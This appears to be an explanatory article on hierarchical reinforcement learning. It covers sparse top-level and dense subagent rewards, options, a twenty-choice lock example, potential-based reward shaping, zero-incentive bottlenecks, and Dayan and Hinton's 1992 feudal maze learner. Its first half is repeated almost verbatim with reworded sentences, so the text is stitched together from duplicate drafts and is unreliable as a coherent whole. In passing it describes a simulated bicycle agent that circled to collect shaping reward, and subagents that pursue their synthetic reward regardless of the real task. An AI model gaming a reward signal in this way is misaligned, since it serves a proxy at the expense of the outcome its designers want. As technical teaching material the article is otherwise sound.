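# Hierarchical reinforcement learning with densely rewarded subagents under a sparsely rewarded top level

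## How a rarely rewarded top level and often rewarded subagents learn together

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent into levels. A top-level agent makes a few long-lasting decisions, assigning part of the task to a subagent each time, and the subagent carries out that part through many small actions.

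One version of the design also splits the reward. The top-level agent earns the task reward, which measures the outcome the designers want and may arrive only once, at the end. Each subagent earns a synthetic reward, which the system generates along the way to measure how well the subagent is doing its own part. Researchers have not settled on names for the two levels, and also call the top-level agent a manager, meta-controller, main agent or orchestrator, and the subagent a worker or controller.

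Researchers have built such systems since 1992, first for mazes and more recently for teams of language models. A 2016 paper on AI safety proposed using them to train agents whose work people can judge only occasionally. A subagent can learn quickly because it is trained on a signal other than the task reward, but this is also dangerous because nothing in the basic design makes the two signals agree.

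### States, rewards and returns

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as a robot's joint positions or a game's screen, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of choosing each available action in every state.

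The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 1 to the return if it arrives on the next step, about 0.135 on the twentieth, and about 0.00003 on the hundredth.

Many methods work by estimating Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and behaves as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, the best-known of them, corrects the estimate after every step:

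Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the gap between what the agent expected before acting and the sum of the reward it received and what it now expects.

This formula also shows why rare rewards are hard to learn from. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the environment gives no reward until the task is complete. Then the bracketed term is zero at every step, and the agent learns nothing until it completes the task by chance. Such a reward, which is zero at almost every step, is called sparse. A dense reward gives information at many or all steps, as when a walking robot gets a small reward for each centimetre it moves forward.

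Even after the agent happens to reach a reward, it has to work out which of its earlier decisions led to it, a problem called credit assignment. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) compare the agent to a researcher looking back on an experiment. The researcher will find out what mattered much sooner by reviewing a few large choices, such as how to prepare the data, than by reviewing every keystroke. A hierarchy gives the agent those large choices to review. It also changes how the agent explores, because a random choice among subgoals moves it further than a random low-level action.

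### The two-level loop

A subgoal is what the top-level agent sets for a subagent, such as a state to reach, a direction to move in, or a written instruction. When each subgoal lasts at most k steps, the two levels learn together as follows.

1. The top-level agent observes the state s and picks a subgoal g.
2. The subagent observes the state and g, and acts. After each action a critic, a component inside the system, checks the new state against g and issues synthetic reward. The subagent learns from every one of these steps.
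3. Meanwhile the system adds up whatever task reward the environment pays. Usually the sum is zero.
4. When the subagent reaches g, or the k steps run out, the top-level agent receives the sum. It stores a single record (the state where it chose, the subgoal, the summed task reward, the state where things ended up), learns from it, and chooses again.

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the two objectives side by side. The subagent maximises its discounted synthetic reward for the current subgoal,

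Rₜ(g) = rₜ(g) + γ rₜ₊₁(g) + γ² rₜ₊₂(g) + …

and the top-level agent maximises the discounted task reward,

Fₜ = fₜ + γ fₜ₊₁ + γ² fₜ₊₂ + …

The subagent's objective, in the first line, does not include the task reward f. It depends only on whether the subagent met its subgoals, however badly the whole task goes.

How dense the synthetic reward is depends on the critic. The critic of Kulkarni and colleagues rewards the subagent for reaching the subgoal, so the signal is still an occasional one, and it is frequent only because subgoals are closer than the end of the game. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use something denser. Their top-level agent issues a new subgoal every c steps in the form of a desired change of position, and the synthetic reward at each step is minus the distance that remains:

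r = −‖ sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁ ‖

Every action therefore visibly changes the subagent's score, even in the first minutes of training, before either level has received any task reward.

### Options, and decisions that last different lengths of time

Ordinary Q-learning assumes that every decision lasts one step, but the top level's decisions last longer. The standard solution comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, who define an option as three things: a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a stopping condition that gives, for each state, the probability of ending there. In their example of opening a door, the agent may start the option wherever there is a door, the policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and the option stops when the door is open. A single ordinary action also counts as an option, one that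 always stops after one step.

Once the options are fixed, choosing among them is itself a well-behaved decision problem, a semi-Markov decision process, in which each decision takes a variable amount of time. The Q-learning update needs only a small change:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Now o is an option, k is the number of steps it ran, r is the discounted reward it gathered over those steps, and s′ is the state where it stopped. Because γ is raised to the power k, an option that takes fifty steps to reach a good state is worth less than one that takes five. Kulkarni and colleagues instead write their top-level target with γ applied once per subgoal, however long the subgoal took, which removes much of the incentive to prefer quick subgoals.

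Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where each move goes in the wrong direction one time in three. They gave the agent eight ready-made options, each of which takes it from anywhere in a room to one of that room's hallways. Planning with single moves spread correct values outward from the goal one cell at a time. Planning with the hallway options spread them a room at a time and found the best policy for the whole grid in two passes. During learning, the agent with options also reached the goal much sooner, even in the first episode.

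The goal in that test was a hallway, which is where the options lead. With the goal in the middle of a room instead, an agent restricted to hallway options did worse in the long run than one with only single moves, because hallway options reach such a goal only by accident. In any hierarchy, a fixed set of options may exclude the best policy, which single actions can always express. The update above converges to the best policy that the options allow.

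That convergence also depends on the options being fixed. In the two-level loop the subagent is still learning, so a subgoal that once led nowhere may now lead to the exit, and the top-level agent's old records no longer reflect how the subagent behaves. This problem is called non-stationarity, and much of the engineering in later systems is meant to deal with it. The hallway options avoided it, and needed no synthetic reward, because people had written them by hand. An option that has to learn its own policy needs an objective. Klissarov and colleagues call the usual one an option reward, which they distinguish from the environment's reward.

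### A lock with twenty choices

As an example of how much this can save, suppose a lock opens after 20 correct left-or-right choices in a row and gives no other reward. Random play opens it on average once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) tries.

Suppose there is now a checkpoint after every five choices, and a subagent is rewarded for reaching it. A segment of five choices has 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences, so random play gets through a segment once in about 32 tries, and getting through each of the four segments once takes about 128 tries in total. The top-level agent's reward is as sparse as before, and it still has to learn to request the checkpoints in the right order. But it has far less to search, because choosing among four subgoals at four points gives 4⁴ = 256 plans, one of which opens the lock.

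The spacing matters a good deal, since closer checkpoints make the subagent's work easier and the top level's harder:

| Choices per segment | Segments | Tries to learn every segment | Plans for the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,048 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 128 | 256 |
| 4 | 5 | 80 | 3,125 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 10,000,000,000 |

The example relies on three favourable assumptions. The first is that somebody knows where the checkpoints are. The second is that the checkpoints lie on the path to the solution. A subagent can learn to reach a decoy in 32 tries just as easily, but no plan that includes the decoy ever earns the top level a reward. The third is that the subagent can practise from each checkpoint. If every attempt has to begin at the start of the lock, the subagent must first replay the segments it already knows, which raises the total from 640 individual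 choices to 1,600. That is still a small number, but it assumes perfect replay. A subagent that gets each segment right nine times in ten will reach the last one in only 73% of its attempts.

Published analyses of similar problems find the same gap. An appendix to *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on searching for molecular shapes, analyses a lock with T choices. Random exploration on the full lock takes a number of samples that grows like 2ᵀ, while practising on shorter locks first reduces the growth to roughly T³. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) proves a more general result for sparse problems that split into subproblems. Under its assumptions, the upper bound on the samples needed is lower for a hierarchical learner than for a flat one (a single policy with no levels), by a factor that grows with the number of states.

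A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states can also keep the number of samples needed from growing exponentially, without any levels or subgoals. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a chain-shaped problem whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. With the task reward alone, the expected number of samples is at least 2ⁿ¹ − 1, which is 1,048,575 for n₁ = 20. Adding the bonus reduces this to n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), or 840 if both numbers are 20. Adding a learned shaping reward as well reduces it to at most 42.

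So comparing a hierarchy with a flat agent that explores at random makes the hierarchy look better than it should. A fairer comparison is with a flat agent that has a good exploration bonus, and there the evidence for hierarchy is stronger than the chain suggests. *DISCOVER* (2025) presents a method that picks its own intermediate goals on the way to a distant target, and compares it with exploration methods that set no such goals, including some driven by curiosity. The curiosity-driven agents explored faster than the other baselines, yet none reached the target within the allotted episodes, even in the simple versions of the tasks. The agent with intermediate goals learned to solve them. This result is about choosing goals, though, which doesn't require a second agent.

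### Shaping, and the guarantee that subagents lack

A dense reward in the wrong place can be worse than none. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes this problem in an environment it calls a "diabolical combination lock". Random play finds the full reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, while an agent that leaves the correct path has a 50% chance of getting a smaller reward of 0.1, so an agent that learns from the rewards it finds will learn to leave the path.

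Adding rewards to guide a learner is called reward shaping, and there is a way to do it safely. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state, for instance an estimate of how near the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′ the designer adds to the task reward

F(s, a, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

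To see why this cannot mislead the agent, add up the extra rewards over the first three steps, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel. The term with the growing power of γ shrinks to zero as the steps go on (in a task that ends, the designer sets Φ to zero in the final state), leaving only −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

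The cancelling prevents an agent from collecting endless reward by going in circles. In 1998, a simulated bicycle rider that was rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to do this. With a potential-based reward, the rider would lose by moving away from the goal whatever it had gained by approaching it. Ng and colleagues also show that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward carries the guarantee. Potential-based shaping can still change how fast the agent learns. It has the same effect as starting the agent's Q estimates at Φ instead of zero, and a poor choice of Φ will slow learning.

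A subagent's synthetic reward usually falls outside this theorem because it replaces the task reward, whereas Ng and colleagues add F to the task reward. For example, a subagent that maximises the distance reward −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖ will head for the goal gₜ whether or not it is worth reaching, and will break things on the way if the formula does not penalise the damage.

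## How a rarely rewarded top level and often rewarded subagents learn together

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent into levels. A top-level agent makes a few long-lasting decisions, each of which assigns part of the job to a subagent, which carries it out through many small actions.

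One version of the design also splits the reward. The top-level agent earns the task reward, which measures the outcome the designers want and may arrive only once, at the end. Each subagent earns a synthetic reward, which the system generates along the way to measure how well the subagent is doing its own part of the task. The top-level agent is also called a manager, meta-controller, main agent or orchestrator, and the subagent is also called a worker or controller.

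Researchers have built such systems since 1992, first for mazes and recently for teams of language models. A 2016 paper on AI safety proposed the arrangement for training agents whose work people can judge only occasionally. A subagent can learn quickly because it learns from a signal other than the task reward, but this is also dangerous because nothing in the basic design makes the two signals agree.

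### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as a robot's joint positions or a game's screen, and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each available action in every state.

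The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 1 to the return if it arrives on the next step, about 0.135 if it arrives on the twentieth, and about 0.00003 if it arrives on the hundredth.

Many methods work by estimating Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and behaves as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, the best-known of them, corrects the estimate after every step:

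Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which combines the reward just received with the value of the new state.

This formula also shows why rare rewards are hard to learn from. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the environment gives no reward until the task is complete. Then the bracket stays at zero, and the agent learns nothing, until it completes the task by chance. A reward that is zero at almost every step is called sparse. A dense reward gives information at many or all steps, such as a small reward for each centimetre a walking robot moves forward.

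Even after the agent reaches a reward by luck, it has to work out which of its earlier decisions caused it, a problem called credit assignment. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) compare the agent to a researcher looking back on an experiment, who will find out what mattered much sooner by reviewing a few large choices, such as how to prepare the data, than by reviewing every keystroke. A hierarchy gives the agent such large choices to review. It also changes how the agent explores, because choosing a subgoal at random moves it further than taking a single random low-level action.

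### The two-level loop

A subgoal is whatever the top-level agent sets for a subagent, such as a state to reach, a direction to move in, or a written instruction. When each subgoal lasts at most k steps, the two levels learn together as follows.

1. The top-level agent observes the state s and picks a subgoal g.
2. The subagent observes the state and g, and acts. After each action a critic, a component inside the system, checks the new state against g and issues synthetic reward. The subagent learns from every one of these steps.
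3. Meanwhile the system adds up whatever task reward the environment pays. Usually the sum is zero.
4. When the subagent reaches g, or the k steps run out, the top-level agent receives the sum. It stores a single record (the state where it chose, the subgoal, the summed task reward, the state where things ended up), learns from it, and chooses again.

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the two objectives side by side. The subagent maximises its discounted synthetic reward for the current subgoal,

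Rₜ(g) = rₜ(g) + γ rₜ₊₁(g) + γ² rₜ₊₂(g) + …

and the top-level agent maximises the discounted task reward,

Fₜ = fₜ + γ fₜ₊₁ + γ² fₜ₊₂ + …

The first line does not include the task reward f, so a subagent that meets its subgoals gets full reward no matter how badly the whole task goes.

How dense the synthetic reward is depends on the critic. The critic of Kulkarni and colleagues rewards the subagent for reaching the subgoal, so the signal is still an occasional one, and it is frequent only because subgoals are closer than the end of the game. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use something denser. Their top-level agent issues a new subgoal every c steps in the form of a desired change of position, and the synthetic reward at each step is minus the distance that remains:

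r = −‖ sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁ ‖

Every action therefore makes a difference to the subagent's score from the start of training, before either level has come across any task reward.

### Options, and decisions that last different lengths of time

Ordinary Q-learning assumes that every decision takes one step, but the top level's decisions take longer. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) provided the standard solution. It defines an option as having three parts: a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a stopping condition that gives, for each state, the probability of stopping there. In the paper's example of opening a door, the agent may start the option wherever there is a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. A single ordinary action is also an option, which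 always stops after one step.

Once the options are fixed, choosing among them is itself a well-behaved decision problem, a semi-Markov decision process, in which each decision takes a variable amount of time. The Q-learning update needs only a small change:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Now o is an option, k is the number of steps it ran, r is the discounted reward it gathered over those steps, and s′ is the state where it stopped. The exponent on γ accounts for time, so an option that takes fifty steps to reach a good state is worth less than one that takes five. Kulkarni and colleagues write their top-level target without this exponent, applying γ once per subgoal however long the subgoal takes, which removes much of the incentive to choose quick subgoals.

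Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where each move goes in an unintended direction one time in three. They gave the agent eight ready-made options, each of which took it from anywhere in a room to one of that room's hallways. When planning used single moves, correct values spread outward from the goal one cell at a time. With the hallway options, they spread one room at a time, and two passes were enough to find the best policy for the whole grid. The agent with options also reached the goal much sooner during learning, even in the first episode.

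The goal in that test was a hallway, which is where the options lead. With the goal in the middle of a room instead, an agent restricted to hallway options did worse in the long run than one with only single moves, because hallway options reach such a goal only by chance. In any hierarchy, a fixed set of options may exclude the best policy, even though single actions can always express it. The update above converges to the best policy that the options allow.

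That convergence also assumes that the options are fixed. In the two-level loop the subagent is still learning, so a subgoal that led nowhere early in training may lead to the exit later, and the top-level agent's old records describe how an earlier version of the subagent behaved. This problem is called non-stationarity, and much of the engineering in later systems addresses it. The hallway options avoided it, and needed no synthetic reward, because people had written them by hand. An option that has to learn its own policy needs an objective, and Klissarov and colleagues call the usual one an option reward, as distinct from the environment's reward.

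### A lock with twenty choices

Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct choices in a row, each between left and right, and gives a reward only when it opens. Random play opens it on average once in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, tries.

Suppose there is a checkpoint after every five choices, and a subagent is rewarded for reaching it. A segment of five choices has 2⁵ = 32 possible sequences, so random play gets through a segment once in about 32 tries, and through all four segments in about 128. The top-level agent must still learn to choose the checkpoints in the right order. Its reward is as sparse as before, but it has far less to search. Choosing among four subgoals at four points gives it 4⁴ = 256 possible plans, one of which opens the lock.

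The spacing matters a good deal, since closer checkpoints make the subagent's work easier and the top level's harder:

| Choices per segment | Segments | Tries to learn every segment | Plans for the top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,048 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 128 | 256 |
| 4 | 5 | 80 | 3,125 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 10,000,000,000 |

These numbers rest on the generous assumptions that someone knows where the checkpoints are, that the checkpoints lie on the path to the solution, and that the subagent can practise from each one. A subagent can learn to reach a checkpoint off that path in 32 tries just as easily, but no plan that ends there is ever rewarded. If every attempt must begin at the start of the lock, the subagent must first replay the segments it already knows, which raises the total from 640 individual choices to 1,600. That total is still small, but it depends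 on perfect replay. A subagent that gets each segment right nine times in ten will reach the last one in only 73% of its attempts.

The same gap appears in published analyses of similar problems. An appendix to *TorsionNet* (2020), a paper on searching for molecular shapes, analyses a lock with T choices. Solving it directly by random exploration takes a number of samples that grows like 2ᵀ, while practising on shorter locks first reduces this growth to roughly T³. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) proves a more general result for sparse problems that split into subproblems. Under its assumptions, the bound on the samples a hierarchical learner needs is lower than the bound for a flat agent (a single policy with no levels) by a factor that grows with the number of states.

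Adding rewards to a task can also avoid exponential growth in the number of samples needed, without a hierarchy. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a chain-shaped problem whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. With the task reward alone, the expected number of samples is at least 2^n₁ − 1, which is 1,048,575 for n₁ = 20. Adding an exploration bonus, with no levels or subgoals, reduces this to n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), or 840 if both numbers are 20. Adding a shaping reward as well reduces the 840 to at most 42.

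Comparing a hierarchy with a flat agent that explores at random therefore overstates what the hierarchy contributes. A flat agent with a good exploration bonus is a fairer baseline, and against it subgoals do better in practice than the chain would suggest. *DISCOVER* (2025) presents a method that picks its own intermediate goals on the way to a distant target, and compares it with exploration methods that set no such goals, including some that reward curiosity. The curiosity-driven agents explored faster than the other baselines, but none reached the target within the allotted episodes, even in the simple versions of the tasks. The agent with intermediate goals learned to solve them fairly quickly. This result supports choosing intermediate goals, but a single agent can do that without a second agent to choose them.

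### Shaping, and the guarantee that subagents lack

A dense reward can be worse than none if it draws the agent away from the main reward. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an environment called the "diabolical combination lock", where random play finds the full reward with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. When the agent leaves the correct path, it has an even chance of a consolation reward of 0.1. An agent that learns from the rewards it finds will therefore learn to leave the path.

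Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide a learner, and there is a way to do it safely. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state, for instance an estimate of how near the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′ the designer adds to the task reward

F(s, a, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

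To see why this leaves the best policy alone, add up the extra rewards over the first three steps, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel. The term with the growing power of γ approaches zero as the steps go on (in a task that ends, the designer sets Φ to zero in the final state), leaving only −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

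The cancelling prevents an agent from collecting endless added reward by going in circles. In 1998, a simulated bicycle rider whose designers rewarded it for progress towards a goal learned to do exactly that. Under potential-based shaping, it would have lost as much reward by moving away from the goal as it gained by approaching it. Ng and colleagues also show that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward has the guarantee. Potential-based shaping can still change the speed of learning. It has the same effect as starting the agent's Q estimates at Φ instead of zero, and a poor choice of Φ may slow the agent down.

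This theorem usually does not cover a subagent's synthetic reward, because it concerns a term that the designer adds to the task reward, and in the two-level loop the synthetic reward replaces the task reward. A better formula for the synthetic reward would not by itself make the theorem apply. A subagent that maximises the distance formula of Nachum and colleagues will head for g whether or not g is worth reaching, and any damage it does on the way lowers its reward only if the damage affects the distance.

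A designer could restore the guarantee by giving the subagent the task reward plus a potential-based term, but the subagent's best policy would then depend again on what happens at the end of the whole task, after other subagents have acted. The subagent would no longer have the short, separate problem that made learning quick. A designer could also shape the synthetic reward itself with a potential, which preserves the best policy for reaching the subgoal but is little help if the subgoal is wrong.

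### When the necessary steps pay nothing

The savings in the lock example came from rewarding the subagent at the right places. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) tests what happens without those rewards. It treats a task as a map of states and the transitions between them, and defines a bottleneck as a smallest set of transitions whose removal cuts the start off from the goal, so every successful attempt must use at least one of them. A bottleneck has "zero-incentive dynamics" if none of its transitions gives more than the ordinary reward, which is usually zero.

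The test bed is a grid with four agents and three laser beams. An agent can stand in a beam of its own colour to let the others pass, but an agent that walks into a beam of another colour dies, which subtracts a point and ends the episode. Collecting a gem or reaching the exit earns a point, but getting past a laser earns nothing.

Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five methods on this grid for 4 million steps, with 16 runs of each. VDN, QMIX and QPLEX are general methods for training cooperating agents. MASER finds states in past experience that preceded high returns and rewards the agents for reaching them. HAVEN is a two-level hierarchy of the kind described above, whose top-level agent sets subgoals every three steps. Neither MASER nor HAVEN did better than VDN, which earlier work had shown to fail on the same map. When they added a potential-based reward for crossing each laser, all five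 methods learned to bring every agent to the exit.

The same networks could coordinate well on the same map in the second run, so the missing reward is the most likely cause of the failure in the first. Molinghen and Lenaerts suggest that MASER and HAVEN need some reward at a subgoal before they can identify it as one. For HAVEN, this means the top level still has a sparse-reward problem. Until task reward arrives, the top-level agent has no basis for preferring one subgoal to another, and a subagent that pursues useless subgoals well does not bring that reward any closer.

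The timing of rewards also mattered. On a smaller map with two lasers, VDN learned a better policy the sooner it received the reward for crossing a laser, with delays ranging from zero to four steps and the number of rewards held constant. In another test, removing up to four unrewarded moves from a small map raised the reward density, the share of all transitions that give a reward. An agent moving at random then reached the exit less often, presumably because it had fewer routes to it. This is a counterexample to the idea that denser rewards always make a task easier, but the density rose only from about 2.97% to 3.09%, so the test doesn't show how often the idea fails.

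The failure on the laser grid is solid evidence that two subgoal methods do not work in one cooperative environment. Molinghen and Lenaerts concluded more broadly in July 2025 that no countermeasure existed, which seems too strong for sparse tasks in general. Two months earlier, *DISCOVER* had reported success on different tasks with intermediate goals that the environment did not reward.

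## The feudal maze learner of 1992

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, by Dayan and Hinton, described a maze learner in 1992 in which only the top level works for the task reward. Every lower level earns reward for obeying the level above it. They modelled this on a feudal estate, where each lord has complete power over his vassals and answers to a lord of his own. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) credits Dayan and Hinton with the first idea for hierarchical reinforcement learning, but they cite two earlier treatments of such systems, by Hinton in 1987 and by Watkins in 1989, who proposed Q-learning.

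### A maze cut into quarters

Dayan and Hinton explain their method on a maze of 8 by 8 squares with a U-shaped barrier, where the agent has to find a goal square whose position it does not know at first. They divide the maze into four quarters and each quarter into four blocks of four squares. Level 0 is the whole maze, level 1 the 4 quarters, level 2 the 16 blocks and level 3 the 64 squares. They write the square at position (6,6) on level 3 as 3-(6,6). Moving south lowers the second coordinate by one, and moving east lowers the first.

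Every region larger than a single square has a manager, which makes 21 managers. A manager gives commands to the sub-manager of whichever smaller region the agent is in. It can command a move to the neighbouring region to the north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal within the present region. The middle managers both give and receive commands, so each is a top-level agent to the managers below it and a subagent to the one above.

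| Manager of | How many | Position it receives | Commands it receives | Commands it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole maze (level 0) | 1 | Which quarter the agent is in | Search | N, S, E, W, search |
| A quarter (level 1) | 4 | Which block | N, S, E, W, search | N, S, E, W, search |
| A block (level 2) | 16 | Which square | N, S, E, W, search | N, S, E, W |

The first and last rows are special cases. The agent cannot leave the maze, so the top manager is always searching. A block manager can only move the agent, because a single square contains nothing to search.

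Each manager learns a table of Q values, with an entry for every combination of the agent's position, the command the manager has received and the command it might give. The entry estimates the length of the path to fulfilling the command received, so the manager usually picks the command with the lowest value, though it sometimes tries another. On the 8-by-8 grid the tables have up to 1,700 entries in total, while an ordinary Q-learner needs 256 (four moves in each of 64 squares). The hierarchy needs more because it stores routes for commands that the current goal may never require.

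### Reward hiding and information hiding

Reward hiding is one of two rules that govern what passes between the levels. A manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out the command it gave, "whether or not this satisfies the commands of the super-managers" (a super-manager is the manager's own manager). The sub-manager therefore earns its reward for carrying out even a mistaken command, but earns nothing if it fails to carry out the command, even if its moves happen to achieve what the manager wanted.

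Under information hiding, a manager receives the state of the maze only at the resolution of its own commands. The top manager's table has one position for each quarter, so it does not distinguish between squares within a quarter. A sub-manager does not receive the command its manager is working under, nor does a super-manager receive the choices its manager made to carry out a command. A manager still needs information on whether its sub-manager carried out the command and at what cost.

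### One command, down the levels and back

In Dayan and Hinton's example, the agent starts at 3-(6,6), in block 2-(3,3) and quarter 1-(2,2), when the top manager commands a move south. With the goal at 3-(3,3), and ignoring the barrier, their rules lead to the following steps.

1. The top manager, which has only the agent's quarter to go on, commands South. This means reaching quarter 1-(2,1).
2. The manager of quarter 1-(2,2) receives that command and the agent's block. Its table gives the estimated path length, for each move it could command, to the two blocks just across the border, 2-(3,2) and 2-(4,2). It also commands South.
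3. The manager of block 2-(3,3) receives "South" and the agent's square. It moves the agent south to 3-(6,5), which is in the same block, and south again to 3-(6,4).

The first move changes only the agent's square, so only the block manager updates its table. The second move takes the agent into a new square, a new block and a new quarter at once. The block manager earns a reward for obeying the quarter manager, and the quarter manager earns one for obeying the top manager. All three managers update their tables, even though the agent has not yet found the goal.

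If the top manager now mistakenly commands North, back to the quarter the agent has just left, the manager of quarter 1-(2,1) earns its full reward for getting the agent there, although the agent is now further from the goal. The quarter manager also gets useful practice in going north. The mistake lengthens the top manager's path to the goal, so the top manager gradually learns not to command North from that quarter.

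A sub-manager can also reach the goal by disobeying. Suppose the agent is at 3-(4,3), one square west of the goal, and the quarter manager commands the block manager to go North when it should have commanded a search. The block manager tries East instead, and the agent lands on the goal. The block manager gets no reward, because its command was North.

The managers above don't learn from this success either. A manager updates its table only if the managers below it did as they were told, a restriction that Dayan and Hinton describe as learning only from "the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers". The restriction addresses a problem that flat agents don't have. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a hierarchy has to assign credit between levels as well as over time, by working out whether a bad result came from a poor goal or from a failure to carry it out. The restriction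 keeps a sub-manager's failures from counting against a command that may have been sensible. As a result, the upper levels also discard a good deal of experience, including lucky discoveries of the goal.

Some commands cannot be carried out, such as a command to find the goal in a quarter that does not contain it. Control normally returns to a manager only when the agent enters a different region at that manager's level, so the system needs a time limit to end such attempts.

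### Why obedience is easier to learn than the task

Leaving a block takes one or two moves if no barrier is in the way, so a block manager can earn reward every few moves from the start of training, when the agent may not yet have found the goal. Reward hiding makes this possible. If sub-managers earned reward only when the whole system succeeded, they would earn nothing for finding a good route south whenever south was the wrong way to go. Dayan and Hinton point out that low-level managers can become quite competent before the system has reached its highest goal even once.

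The same rule makes the learning reusable. Whether the agent left a block on its south side does not depend on where the goal is, so the routes a manager has learned for north, south, east and west remain correct if the goal moves. Only the search command depends on the goal's position. When the managers at every level are under a search command, they obey it by reaching the goal, which is how the task reward reaches the squares.

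The designers, however, have to supply the test for obedience. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, notes that they fix the commands and their reward functions before learning begins. The test takes almost no effort to write for a maze, since a program can compare two positions. Dayan and Hinton suggest that managers could also find their own goals by recording the changes of state they have seen and setting those as tasks, as long as they reward them consistently.

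### The race against ordinary Q-learning

Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with standard one-step Q-learning in a larger maze of 32 by 32 squares. They trained both to find a goal, then moved the goal and trained them again. At intervals over 500 learning iterations, they measured how many steps each agent took to reach the goal, averaged over all possible test positions.

The feudal system was slower at first. Many of its moves did not carry out the commands from above, and it had to learn not to attempt impossible moves or search in the wrong places. After a while it overtook the ordinary learner and improved much more quickly. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to better exploration, because a manager that favours another part of the maze can send the agent there without making it explore every square on the way. In tests on mazes of different sizes, the advantage appeared after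 fewer iterations when the task was more complex.

The pattern was similar after the goal moved. The feudal system was slow to stop searching the old place, but then it explored efficiently because its lower levels had already learned to move around the maze. The system had even learned moves that it hadn't needed for the first goal, such as going east from quarter 1-(2,2) to quarter 1-(1,2). The ordinary learner's values all concerned routes to the old goal.

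At first the levels learned entirely from the bottom up, as one would expect when a manager can learn only from sub-managers that obey it. Later the upper levels learned good commands and began to guide the lower ones. They could do so quickly because a coarse map has few positions to learn about.

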